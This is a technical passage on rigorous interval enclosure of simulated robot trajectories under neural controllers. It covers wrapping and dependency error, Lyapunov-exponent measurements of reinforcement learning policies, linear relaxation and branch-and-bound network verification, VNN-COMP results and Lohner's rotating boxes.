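Positive and negative terms can cancel in the product for δ but not in the product for r. The tightest axis-aligned box around the true states has radii |J_N₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀| r₀, and the wrapping error is the amount by which r_N exceeds these radii. These formulas hold for boxes small enough that J hardly changes across them. Evaluating the simulator's formulas term by term also adds dependency error.

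If J is the same at every step, its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, sets the long-run rate of growth. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies cases in which a matrix has a spectral radius below 1, but taking the absolute value of each entry gives a matrix with a spectral radius above 1. In these cases, the true sequence converges while the interval widths grow without limit.

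If J has no negative entries, boxes grow at the same rate as true differences. This is the case for the upright pendulum with its motor off. But a controller stabilises a system by pushing against deviations, which puts negative entries in J, and box arithmetic discards their signs.

### The harmonic oscillator

A mass on a spring, with its units chosen so that its acceleration is −x, shows how large the gap can become. Explicit Euler gives

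xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + hvₖ and vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − hxₖ.

The Jacobian, with rows (1, h) and (−h, 1), rotates every difference slightly and stretches it by a factor of √(1 + h²). Removing the minus sign gives rows (1, h) and (h, 1), which turn a square box of radius r into one of radius (1 + h)r.

The cartpole trajectories in the 2023 study are 2,000 steps long. Over that many steps with h = 0.01, the true difference grows by a factor of 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.1, while the box grows by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.4 × 10⁸. A box with a starting radius of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore reaches a radius of 0.044, although the true states are still within about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ of one another.

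Shorter steps don't help, because the growth factor over a simulated time T is (1 + h)^(T/h), which approaches eᵀ as h shrinks. For 20 seconds the limit is 4.9 × 10⁸, slightly worse than before. Semi-implicit Euler doesn't help much either. It stops true differences from growing in the long run, but the box still grows by a factor of about 4.0 × 10⁸. Also treating the two occurrences of x in the position update as independent raises the factor to 4.9 × 10⁸, so dependency error adds little in this system.

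Describing the state by its distance from the origin and its angle removes the problem. Each explicit Euler step then multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²) and changes the angle by a fixed amount, so the Jacobian is diagonal and boxes grow no faster than true differences. Few robots have such convenient coordinates, but Lohner's method, which *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) uses, similarly keeps each box in a coordinate frame suited to its shape.

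### Coupling between more variables

How fast boxes grow depends on how strongly the state variables affect one another, because each new value includes error from every variable that influences it. Adding variables doesn't in itself make boxes grow faster. Twenty-seven separate oscillators have 54 state variables, as many as the Control Suite's humanoid, and each box still grows by 1% per step.

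Suppose springs with the same stiffness also connect each of the 27 masses to every other mass. The force on a mass then depends on its own position with coefficient −27 and on each of the other 26 positions with coefficient 1. The absolute values of these coefficients sum to 53, so the box grows by a factor of 1 + h√53, or about 1.073, per step. Over 2,000 steps, the box grows by a factor of about 10⁶¹, while the true difference grows by a factor of about 16, mostly because of explicit Euler.

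Real robots are less uniform than this. For example, a humanoid's ankle has little influence on the opposite wrist. But a robot's joints affect one another through the forces between its limbs, and a neural controller usually makes every motor command depend on every observation. The box calculation therefore discards many more signs than it does on the cartpole, and the network's layers widen the box further.

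### The precision needed for one trajectory

If the starting state is a single known point, the first box has to be only as wide as the rounding error, about 2⁻ᵖ with p bits. If boxes grow by a factor g per step, the width after N steps is about 2⁻ᵖgᴺ. To keep it below a tolerance τ, the computer needs

p ≥ N log₂ g + log₂(1/τ)

bits. New rounding errors at each step add a few more. The precision therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the logarithm of the growth per step. For the oscillator, N log₂ g is about 29 bits, which double precision can easily supply.

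The 1,000-step pendulum trajectory in the 2023 study needed at least 163 bits, which corresponds to an average growth of up to 2^0.163, or about 12%, per step. The controller was a formula of complexity 9, with no neural network involved:

u = [−(105.9ω + 424.7 sin θ) cos θ + 12.0 sin θ] / 50.6

Applying the recursion to this formula gives an idea of where the bits were used. The estimates below are calculated from the published formula and do not appear in the 2023 paper.

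Near the upright position, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1, so the controlled pendulum obeys dω/dt ≈ −6.28ω − 9.48θ. With semi-implicit Euler and a step of 0.0125, the smallest the study used with this formula, one step is

ωₖ₊₁ ≈ 0.921ωₖ − 0.118θₖ

θₖ₊₁ ≈ 0.012ωₖ + 0.999θₖ.

The controller works well here, shrinking true differences by about 2.9% per step. Removing the minus sign turns this into growth of about 1.3%. If the computer evaluates the original formula term by term, it also adds the effects of gravity and torque, which should partly cancel, and does the same with the old velocity and its damping. The box then grows by 13.3% per step.

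| Quantity near the target | Factor per step | Factor over 1,000 steps | Bits needed for the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.971 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |
| Box with wrapping error only | 1.013 | 6 × 10⁵ | 19 |
| Box with wrapping and dependency error | 1.133 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁴ | 180 |

The last figure is close to the published 163. Some shortfall is expected because the torque is often at its limit during the swing-up, and small errors in the formula have no effect there. With steps of 0.025 and 0.05, the same calculation gives 351 and 669 bits, so the published run probably used the smallest step. If so, most of the precision was needed to offset dependency error, and a better arrangement of the same formula could have made much of that precision unnecessary.

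However, part of the growth in this run is real. The rod starts almost exactly at rest in the hanging position. The controller makes this position unstable so that the rod will swing up, and true differences there grow by about 3.9% per step.

### Could more precision rescue the deep network?

The growth per step for the deep cartpole network is unknown, but the precision required for any given rate is easy to calculate. Over 2,000 steps, boxes that grow by 12% per step require about 330 bits, boxes that double at each step require 2,000, and boxes that grow a hundredfold at each step require about 13,300.

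The network has about 122,000 weights, so 2,000 steps take 244 million multiplications of a weight by an interval, each followed by an addition. Handling both ends of each interval brings the total to about a billion high-precision operations. If each takes a tenth of a microsecond, which is plausible at 330 bits, the run takes about 100 seconds on one processor core. At 13,300 bits it would take between an hour and a day, depending on how the software multiplies long numbers. These hardware assumptions are rough and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

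Even so, running time doesn't seem to rule out proving one bad trajectory of the deep network. Cyranka and colleagues give no running times, so it's hard to tell whether they reached a limit of time, memory or software. A proof would still be out of reach for a network whose intervals widen by many orders of magnitude per step.

More precision can't do the same for a starting set of finite size. Suppose a proof has to cover every start within 0.001 radians of some state near the pendulum's target. The problem fixes that width, so using more bits doesn't reduce it. At 13.3% growth per step, the box reaches a full radian either side of its centre after about 55 steps, or 0.7 seconds, even though the true set shrinks the whole time. Without the dependency error, the box would take about 520 steps to grow that large.

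Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps only for short runs. Offsetting growth by a factor of G in n variables takes about Gⁿ boxes, which is 2 × 10¹⁷ for the oscillator over 2,000 steps. In experiments with Moore's rotating square, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* likewise needed more boxes over time to keep the same accuracy, although the true square never grew.

This limits what the 2023 proofs of persistent solutions mean in practice. If a trajectory stays strictly outside the tolerance around the target, nearby trajectories do too, wherever the simulator map is continuous. But a proof that needs 163 bits covers a starting box only about 10⁻⁴⁹ wide. It shows that the trajectory exists but gives no useful guarantee about the nearby states where a physical pendulum might start.

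### Measuring true sensitivity

The Lyapunov exponent separates true divergence from the errors of interval arithmetic. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, define the maximal exponent by following two trajectories that start a tiny distance ‖δ₀‖ apart and taking the long-run value of

λ = (1/t) ln(‖δₜ‖ / ‖δ₀‖)

in the direction of fastest growth, as ‖δ₀‖ shrinks to zero. If λ is negative, nearby trajectories converge. If it is positive, they separate by a factor of about e^λ per step. For the oscillator under explicit Euler, λ is 0.00005 per step, while the growth of the box has an apparent exponent of 0.00995, about 200 times larger.

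A positive exponent doesn't always mean chaos. In a chaotic system, trajectories keep separating while remaining in a bounded region. In an example by Wang and colleagues, each step multiplies a number by a constant greater than 1 and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. With a constant of 2, the trajectory that starts at zero has a positive exponent of ln 2, but one that starts at 0.000001 reaches 1 after 20 steps and stays there.

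To tell the two apart, Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated one exponent per state variable. The sum of the exponents is the rate at which a small volume of states grows. They classified a system as stable if the largest exponent was negative, chaotic if the largest was positive but the sum was negative, and unstable if both were positive.

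They tested seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: moving a point mass, balancing the cartpole, swinging it up, three walker tasks and making the cheetah run. For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms: SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3. Unlike the other two, DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts future states and trains its policy on those predictions.

For each policy, Young and Pugeault chose 20 starting states, perturbed each by 0.0001 in every state variable, and followed the perturbations for 1,000 steps. Without correction, the perturbations would all eventually line up with the direction of fastest growth, so the program made them perpendicular again and reset their lengths every ten steps. The average logarithm of the growth between resets gives the exponents.

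SAC and TD3 policies were stable on the point mass and both cartpole tasks. DreamerV3 policies were weakly chaotic on all three. On the walker and cheetah, the policies of all three algorithms were chaotic. With no control, the largest exponent was zero in every environment, so the policies affected stability.

The table lists the average exponents for DreamerV3. The last two columns are calculated from them. One gives the precision that a method with no wrapping or dependency error would need to follow a single trajectory for 1,000 steps. The other gives the number of steps in which a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 if nothing limited its growth.

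| Task | State dimension | Largest exponent per step | Bits for 1,000 steps | Steps from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 4 | 0.0326 | 47 | 283 |
| Cartpole balance | 4 | 0.0249 | 36 | 370 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 4 | 0.0149 | 21 | 618 |
| Walker stand | 18 | 0.1688 | 244 | 55 |
| Walker walk | 18 | 0.1614 | 233 | 57 |
| Walker run | 18 | 0.1345 | 194 | 68 |
| Cheetah run | 18 | 0.0337 | 49 | 273 |

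These exponents are numerical estimates from finite runs, with only three trained policies for each combination. They also don't show that having more state variables causes chaos. The walker and cheetah push against the ground, while the cartpole and point mass don't, so dimension and contact change together. The cheetah also has about the same exponent as the four-variable point mass.

Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated arms, pendulums and carts without contact or friction, and measured the largest exponent from the start of an episode until the controller reached its goal. It was −0.08 for the pendulum and −0.16 for the cartpole, but 0.32 for a cart with two poles and 0.81 for a cart with three. Sensitive behaviour therefore doesn't require contact. Dimension doesn't fully explain it either, because the acrobot, a two-link pendulum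 with one motor, has four state variables like the cartpole but an exponent of 0.43.

Ramesh and Ravindran calculated their exponents from equations in continuous time, so the values can't be compared with the per-step figures in the table. Their measurements also stop when the system reaches its goal, so they cover only the swing-up, which may be sensitive even if the controller then holds the poles steadily upright.

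### What sensitivity does to returns

A policy can be chaotic and still perform well. DreamerV3's walking policies earned an average return of about 949 out of a possible 1,000. On the cartpole, its trajectories never settled on a single path, but they stayed in a high-reward region, and the rewards were not sensitive to small changes.

On the walker and cheetah, the rewards were sensitive too. Young and Pugeault changed the initial torso angle of a walker controlled by a SAC policy by 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated visibly after about 50 steps and ended with very different returns. An exponent of 0.16, which comes from a different algorithm, would multiply the initial difference by about 3,000 in that time, to between one and two degrees, which is consistent with the plot.

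Wang and colleagues derive a threshold for this effect. Reinforcement learning usually discounts a reward t steps ahead by a factor of γᵗ. If λ is less than −ln γ, discounting outweighs divergence, and the return changes in proportion to small changes in the start. If λ is greater, their theorem guarantees only that a change of δ in the start alters the return by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ. Their example with the clipped number shows that no better general guarantee is possible.

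With γ = 0.99, as in Young and Pugeault's training, the threshold is 0.01 per step, and every DreamerV3 exponent in the table exceeds it. For the walking task, α is about 0.06, so the starting states would have to be about 68,000 times closer together to halve the guaranteed bound on the difference in return. Wang and colleagues prove this for infinitely long runs. Over a finite episode, the return is smooth if the simulator map is, but its slope can still be very large, so an interval bound on the returns from even a small starting box may be too wide to be useful.

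Sensitivity also affects the search for bad trajectories. With an exponent of 0.16, rounding error in double precision grows to the size of the state itself after about 230 steps. Beyond that point, a 1,000-step simulation is no longer close to the exact trajectory from the same start. A proof would be about the exact trajectory, which might be harmless, so for a chaotic policy the search also needs higher precision.

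### Training policies to be less sensitive

Young and Pugeault propose changing DreamerV3's training to reduce the exponent. DreamerV3's prediction model is random, so it predicts a slightly different future each time it starts from the same state. Their version predicts three futures, measures how far they spread over 15 steps and adds the spread to the training loss. Training then favours actions that keep the predictions close together.

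The largest exponent fell in six of the seven tasks. On the point mass it went from 0.033 to −0.028, which made the system stable. On the standing task it fell from 0.169 to 0.065, but on the walking task it fell only from 0.161 to 0.141. On the cartpole swing-up it rose from 0.015 to 0.024. All the walker and cheetah policies remained chaotic.

The new policies often handled noisy observations better, but the improvements don't match the changes in the exponent. Performance under noise improved on the swing-up, where the exponent rose, and stayed about the same on the standing task, where the exponent fell most. The extra training term may therefore help for reasons other than a lower exponent.

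*GIFT* (2026) fine-tunes a trained policy with a reward that penalises divergence in every observed variable. It reports exponents ten times smaller with no loss of task performance. If the walking policy's exponent fell from 0.16 to 0.016, the precision needed for a perfect 1,000-step enclosure would fall from 233 bits to 23, and a starting difference of 0.0001 would take about 570 steps to reach 1. Such training could help long-horizon proofs more than better arithmetic would, though the proofs would apply to the fine-tuned controller rather than the original.

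### What can still be proved about a chaotic system

No method of enclosing trajectories can remove true divergence. If two starts in a set lead to states one metre apart, every correct enclosure of the set must be at least a metre wide by then. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) computes a similar limit for the exponential of a matrix whose entries are known only as intervals. Its lower bound on the width of any valid answer grows exponentially. Similarly, if two rigorously computed trajectories of a controller from the starting set end far apart, better methods can't make the box narrower than the distance between them.

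Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, call 1/λ the Lyapunov time and treat it as the horizon for useful prediction. For DreamerV3's walking policy, the Lyapunov time is about six steps. The horizon for a proof also depends on the width of the starting set, but only logarithmically, so making the set a thousand times narrower gains about 43 steps.

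Proofs about single trajectories remain possible, because the starting box can be as thin as necessary. The walker would need 233 bits, not many more than the 163 that the pendulum needed, although the walker's figure assumes perfect enclosures and leaves out contact with the ground. Proofs about periodic orbits are also possible, since the theorem that Cyranka and colleagues use doesn't require an orbit to be stable.

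Chaos doesn't always rule out worst-case guarantees, so Young and Pugeault's conclusion that it's "impossible to guarantee worst-case performance in a chaotic control system" is too strong. The logistic map, which replaces a number s with ms(1 − s), is a standard example of chaos when m = 4. Its Lyapunov exponent is then ln 2, so an interval a millionth wide can spread across the whole range from 0 to 1 in about 20 steps. Yet if s is between 0 and 1, so is 4s(1 − s), and therefore the sequence never leaves that range. A proof that a robot's torso stays above a certain height could work the same way, by showing that no step leads out of a safe region, without predicting where in the region the robot will be.

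Long-run averages can also be predictable. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with two sequences of the logistic map that start from nearly equal values. The sequences soon become unrelated, but in the long run both spend the same proportion of time in each part of the range. They also prove that, in reinforcement learning, the distribution of returns varies smoothly with the starting state if nearby states lead to similar probability distributions over next states and discounting is strong enough.

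However, they point out that a deterministic, fully observed chaotic system can violate the assumption, because each state leads to exactly one next state and nearby states move apart. The simulators in the 2023 study are deterministic, so researchers would have to add random noise to the simulator map to use the theorem, and the result would describe the noisy system.

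## How the width and depth of the network loosen the bounds

A deep neural controller adds excess width to the bounds at every simulation step, because interval arithmetic encloses each layer's output in a box before computing the next layer. Wrapping error therefore builds up within a single evaluation of the network, as well as from one simulation step to the next.

### A box passing through the layers

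A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b and applies an activation function to each result. The interval version of this calculation is called interval bound propagation. If the input box has centre c and extends a distance r either side of it in each variable, the matrix step gives

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Each unit in the layer then lies between c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. The usual activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both ends gives the new interval. ReLU, a very common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves [0.2, 0.6] alone, turns [−0.3, 0.5] into [0, 0.5] and shrinks [−0.6, −0.2] to the single point 0.

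For one layer, these bounds are as tight as a box can be. Each unit can reach both ends of its interval, but different units may reach them at different inputs. The bounds start to loosen at the next layer, where they are computed as if the units varied independently.

For example, take two inputs, x₁ between 1.9 and 2.1 and x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. Two hidden units compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is h₁ − h₂. Both units are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The intervals are [2.8, 3.2] for h₁ and [0.8, 1.2] for h₂, which give [1.6, 2.4] for the output. But x₁ cancels, so the output is 2x₂, and its true range is [1.8, 2.2], which is half as wide.

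The same thing happens in larger networks. If the box is so small that no unit's input changes sign, a ReLU network is linear on it. With two hidden layers, let D₁ and D₂ be matrices that keep the active units and set the others to zero. The tightest output radius is |W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁| r, while the layer-by-layer radius is |W₃|D₂|W₂|D₁|W₁| r. As with the Jacobians of the simulator map, terms of opposite sign can cancel only in the first expression, because the second takes absolute values before multiplying.

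### Random weights

If the weights are random, this loss grows with the width of the layer. Let W be the matrix of weights from 400 units to 300 in the deep network of Cyranka and colleagues, and suppose its entries were independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The norm of W, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, would be about σ(√400 + √300), or 37σ. The entries of |W| would average σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ, and they would not cancel because none is negative. The norm of |W| would therefore be about 0.80σ√(400 × 300), or 276σ, which is 7.4 times larger. For a square layer of n units, the norms would be about 2σ√n and 0.80σn, so the ratio would be about 0.4√n.

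The excess width of the final interval follows from a similar calculation. Each input affects the output along many paths, one for every choice of a unit in each hidden layer. With a single hidden layer of m active units, the true effect is a sum of m products with random signs, so its typical size grows like √m. The interval calculation adds the sizes of all m products, which gives a total proportional to m. For L hidden layers with m₁ to m_L active units, the interval is too wide by a factor of about

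(2/π)^(L/2) × √(m₁m₂⋯m_L).

This assumes independent Gaussian weights and a box small enough that no unit switches on or off. The table also assumes half the units are active, which is typical of ReLU networks with random weights.

| Units in the hidden layers | Excess width of the output |
|---|---|
| 10 (the small pendulum network) | 1.8 times |
| 25 (the small cartpole network) | 2.8 times |
| 64, 64 | 20 times |
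| 400, 300 (the deep network) | 110 times |
| 256, 256, 256 | 740 times |
| Seven layers of 250 | 4.5 million times |

The gap between 2.8 and 110 fits the 2023 result of Cyranka and colleagues, who could bound the penalties of the small cartpole network but not those of the deep one.

Trained weights are not independent, so the true factor for the deep network could be well above or below 110. Anyone with the weights can measure it at a given state by computing both matrix products and comparing them, which takes a fraction of a second.

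The limit on the action can also reduce the interval's width. A controller's last operation usually clips or squashes its output to the range from −1 to 1. If the interval before clipping is [1.2, 3.5], the action is exactly 1 and the width is zero. With tanh, a smooth alternative to clipping, an interval of [5, 8] shrinks to a width of about 0.00009. The network may therefore add almost no width while the cartpole swings up at full force. Near the target, where the controller makes fine corrections, the limit doesn't narrow the interval in this way.

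### When interval bounds lose nothing

The two matrix products are equal if and only if, for each input and output, all active paths between them have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. Even one pair of opposing paths makes the true effect smaller than the sum of the absolute effects.

But the condition severely restricts what a controller can do. If every path from an input has the same sign, the output can only rise with that input or only fall. A swing-up controller has to do both. In the complexity-9 pendulum formula, for instance, the torque changes by −2.1 cos θ for each unit of angular velocity, which slows the rod near the upright position and speeds it up near the hanging position. A network that copied this formula would need paths of both signs from the angular velocity, and its interval bounds would be loose wherever both kinds were active.

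### Linear relaxation

A better method tracks how each unit depends on the network's inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verification program α,β-CROWN does this. For a box of inputs x, the program finds coefficients a and a constant d such that the output is at least a·x + d everywhere in the box, along with an upper bound of the same form. The lowest value of a·x + d over the box is easy to calculate by taking the lower end of each input's range where its coefficient is positive and the upper end where it is negative.

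This technique is called linear relaxation, and CROWN is a widely used version of it. Linear relaxation handles the matrix steps exactly. In the small example, h₁ stays x₁ + x₂ and h₂ stays x₁ − x₂, so subtracting h₂ from h₁ gives 2x₂ and the correct interval.

Only the activation functions introduce error into the bounds. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the unit's output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz for any α from 0 to 1. The software adjusts α to tighten the final bound. The upper line is furthest from the true function at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l), or 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1]. A unit whose interval doesn't include zero has no gap.

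In proofs about single trajectories, the boxes can be 10⁻⁴⁰ wide or less. The deep network has 700 hidden units, so 2,000 steps involve 1.4 million intervals, one for each unit at each step. With boxes this narrow, it is very unlikely that any of those intervals includes zero. If none does, linear relaxation would remove almost all of the excess factor of 110.

A rough estimate for the cartpole shows what this could save. Suppose that near the upright position the deep network acts like the rule u = −2θ − 0.32θ̇, which is just strong enough to bring the pole back without oscillation. The estimate ignores the cart's motion. With explicit Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, each unit of u changes the angular velocity by 0.4 per step, and gravity adds 0.39θ to it. The true differences between states shrink by about 6% per step, but the boxes grow.

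| How the computer bounds each step | Growth of the box per step | Bits for 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds through every layer, 110 times too wide | 15-fold | 7,800 |
| Linear bounds for the network, with the physics added separately | 19% | 500 |
| One linear form for the network and physics together | 2.6% | 75 |

The feedback strengths are assumptions, and a controller that reacts more sharply would need more bits, especially in the first row. Even so, the network's width seems to be a removable obstacle for this kind of proof. The last row depends on carrying the linear form through the physics too, which closed-loop verification tools are designed to do.

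Linear bounds take more computation than interval bounds. Interval propagation needs two multiplications per weight, or about 245,000 for the deep network with five inputs. Linear relaxation traces every unit in the second hidden layer back to the inputs, which takes about 2,000 multiplications for each of the unit's two bounds. The whole network takes about 1.4 million, roughly six times as many as with interval propagation. Adding a third hidden layer of 300 units would raise the total to about 75 million, because each bound in that layer would take about 122,000 multiplications, as many as evaluating the original network.

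### Branch and bound

Over wider input boxes, many units might be either on or off, so linear bounds may be too loose to settle a question. α,β-CROWN then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. It can cut the input box in two, which makes every gap smaller, or split a single ReLU unit into on and off cases, which removes that unit's gap. It splits a part again only if its bounds are inconclusive. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once.

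Results from an annual contest for verification programs indicate how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple, which uses linear relaxation without splitting. On ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses splitting, proved all 139 that held.

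With 700 hidden units, splitting could produce 2⁷⁰⁰ cases, or about 5 × 10²¹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network, because the analysis is linked to 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition.

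One set of test problems in the competition translates such formulas into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c conditions becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. For the condition above, one unit can compute ReLU(r − p − q), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, as long as the inputs are all 0 or 1. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Two more units per variable compute p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values, so it is positive if any input isn't 0 or 1.

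The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A program that could quickly answer every such question about networks could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so network verification is NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and in 2026 four programs solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables.

### The largest networks verified so far

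The competition runs every program on cloud computers of equal cost. Each program must either prove a stated property or find an input that violates it. The table gives the best result by any one program in 2026.

| Test set | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
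| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Four programs each proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of the VGG16 network, some of which concern changes to only a single pixel. On the controller-stability set, with its 275 parameters, only α,β-CROWN and a newcomer, Vibecheck, proved any properties. The time limits explain part of the difference, since the stability problems allowed less than half a minute each and the VGG16 problems about 20 minutes.

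The stability problems are also qualitatively harder. Each requires checking whether a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall along every trajectory, falls in one step from every state in a ring-shaped region. The network to be checked combines the controller, the motion of a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, and the Lyapunov function. Both successful programs proved 68 of the 80 properties and found violations of the other 12. The motion comes from a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor's physics, so these proofs don't directly cover the original equations.

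Progress on such problems has been quick. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team described a new way to discard parts of sub-boxes. The team said this more than halved both problem size and running time for neural Lyapunov functions.

A success in the competition gives a weaker guarantee than a computer-assisted proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the programs often run in 32-bit or 64-bit precision without bounding every rounding error. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The scoring also accepts a claimed proof unless another entrant finds a valid counterexample. In the 2026 results, 94 answers from the program NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.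 To meet the standard of the 2023 study, a verifier would have to round its bounds outwards at every operation, and for a long single-trajectory proof it would also need hundreds of bits of precision.

### One question or thousands of steps

The taxiing controller has 203,000 parameters, while the deep cartpole controller has about 122,000 weights. Verifying the taxiing controller was still much easier than following the cartpole for an episode, because each taxiing problem involves a single evaluation of the network.

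A single question starts from a given box, with no error carried over from earlier steps, and the answer is only yes or no. If the question is whether a Lyapunov function decreases, and the true decrease is at least 0.5, a bound that proves a decrease of 0.1 is enough. In a simulation, the full width of each bound carries into the next step. An excess of 10% doesn't change the answer to most single questions, but over 2,000 steps it compounds to a factor of about 10⁸³.

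Verifying the whole episode in a single query doesn't solve the problem, because the combined network would have 4,000 hidden layers, and splitting the starting box would have to make up for the looseness that all of them add to the bounds.

Published closed-loop examples are far shorter. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) combines CROWN with interval bounds on the physics to enclose the motion of a simulated vehicle with four state variables. The controller has two hidden layers of 100 units and makes five decisions during the 1.25-second run. The toolbox doesn't yet account for rounding error.

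### Training a network that is easier to bound

Two networks can behave almost identically and still have very different bounds, just as two ways of writing the same formula can. Designers can therefore train a controller to have tight bounds from the start.

One way to tighten the bounds is to include them in the training loss. At each training step, the program calculates the worst result that interval propagation allows over a small box and adjusts the weights to improve it. The layer-by-layer radius depends on the absolute values of the weights, so this training favours smaller weights and fewer opposing paths. It also pushes the network towards functions that only rise or only fall with each input, which can make the network worse at its task.

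Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained with interval bounds. A classifier's answer must stay the same when every pixel changes by up to a given amount, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN proves that the answer is correct and stays correct under these changes. The last column shows how often α,β-CROWN was still inconclusive after 1,000 seconds.

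| CIFAR-10 network | Pixel change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the smaller pixel change, the wider network is more accurate than the standard network but has a lower certified accuracy. It may not be less robust, because the extra width may only have made the proofs harder. If every unresolved case were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

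Training for the larger change left far fewer cases undecided, but ordinary accuracy fell by more than 26 percentage points. Part of that loss comes from the harder requirement rather than from interval bounds. These figures also don't measure how much return a controller would lose. The stability problems show that the approach works for small controllers, because their designers used branch and bound while training both the controller and the Lyapunov function.

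Another option is to distil the controller, which means training a smaller network to copy its actions. The 25-unit cartpole network is an example. On the random-weight estimate, its interval bounds are about 40 times tighter than the deep network's, but its returns were lower and less consistent.

A proof about the copy also doesn't apply to the original unless their actions are provably close. Verifiers can check this. In the competition's taxiing problems, they had to determine whether a controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula throughout a region, and most of them solved all 60. A proof could then use the linear formula plus the margin in place of the network.

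The margin limits where this substitution is useful. On the cartpole near upright, an uncertainty of 0.01 in the action adds 0.004 to the uncertainty in the angular velocity at every step, however small the starting box is. That error may be acceptable for a short run or a question about a single step. Over a 2,000-step trajectory, it would undo the advantage of high precision, so the proof would have to use the network's own weights.

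## Tighter set representations and what they cost

An axis-aligned box records a range for each variable but not how the variables depend on one another. If the pole leans left only when the cart is on the right, the box still includes states where the pole leans left and the cart is on the left. Other shapes keep more of this dependence but require more computation, which grows with the state dimension n at very different rates depending on the shape.

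### Lohner's rotating boxes

Lohner's method keeps the box but turns it to fit the set. The computer stores a centre c, a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular axes of length 1, and a radius along each axis. At each step it does four things:

1. It applies the simulator map to the centre.
2. It computes the Jacobian J over the box and multiplies it by Q. The columns of JQ show where the step sends each axis.
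3. It factorises JQ into Q′R, where Q′ again has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R has only zeros below its diagonal. This is called QR factorisation.
4. It computes the new radii r′ = |R| r + |Q′ᵀ| e, where e bounds the rounding error and the error from treating the map as linear.

The absolute values still discard minus signs, but only those in R, because Q′ has absorbed the rotation.

For the explicit Euler oscillator, J is a rotation multiplied by √(1 + h²), so R has no negative entries whose signs could be lost. With h = 0.01, the radii grow by a factor of 1.105 over 2,000 steps, exactly as the true set does. If the starting radius is 10⁻¹⁰ and each step adds a rounding error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the excess at the end is about 6 × 10⁻¹³, or 0.6% of the starting radius. The upright box from the same start reached a radius of 0.044.

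The method also helps when a controller pushes the system towards its target. Near the upright position, the boxes for the pendulum under the complexity-9 formula grew by 1.3% per step even without dependency error. In Lohner's coordinates they widen briefly and then shrink by 2.9% per step, as the true differences do. For the linear rule that stood in for the deep cartpole network, the boxes shrink by about 6% per step instead of growing by 2.6%. A 2,000-step enclosure would then need a few spare bits instead of 75.

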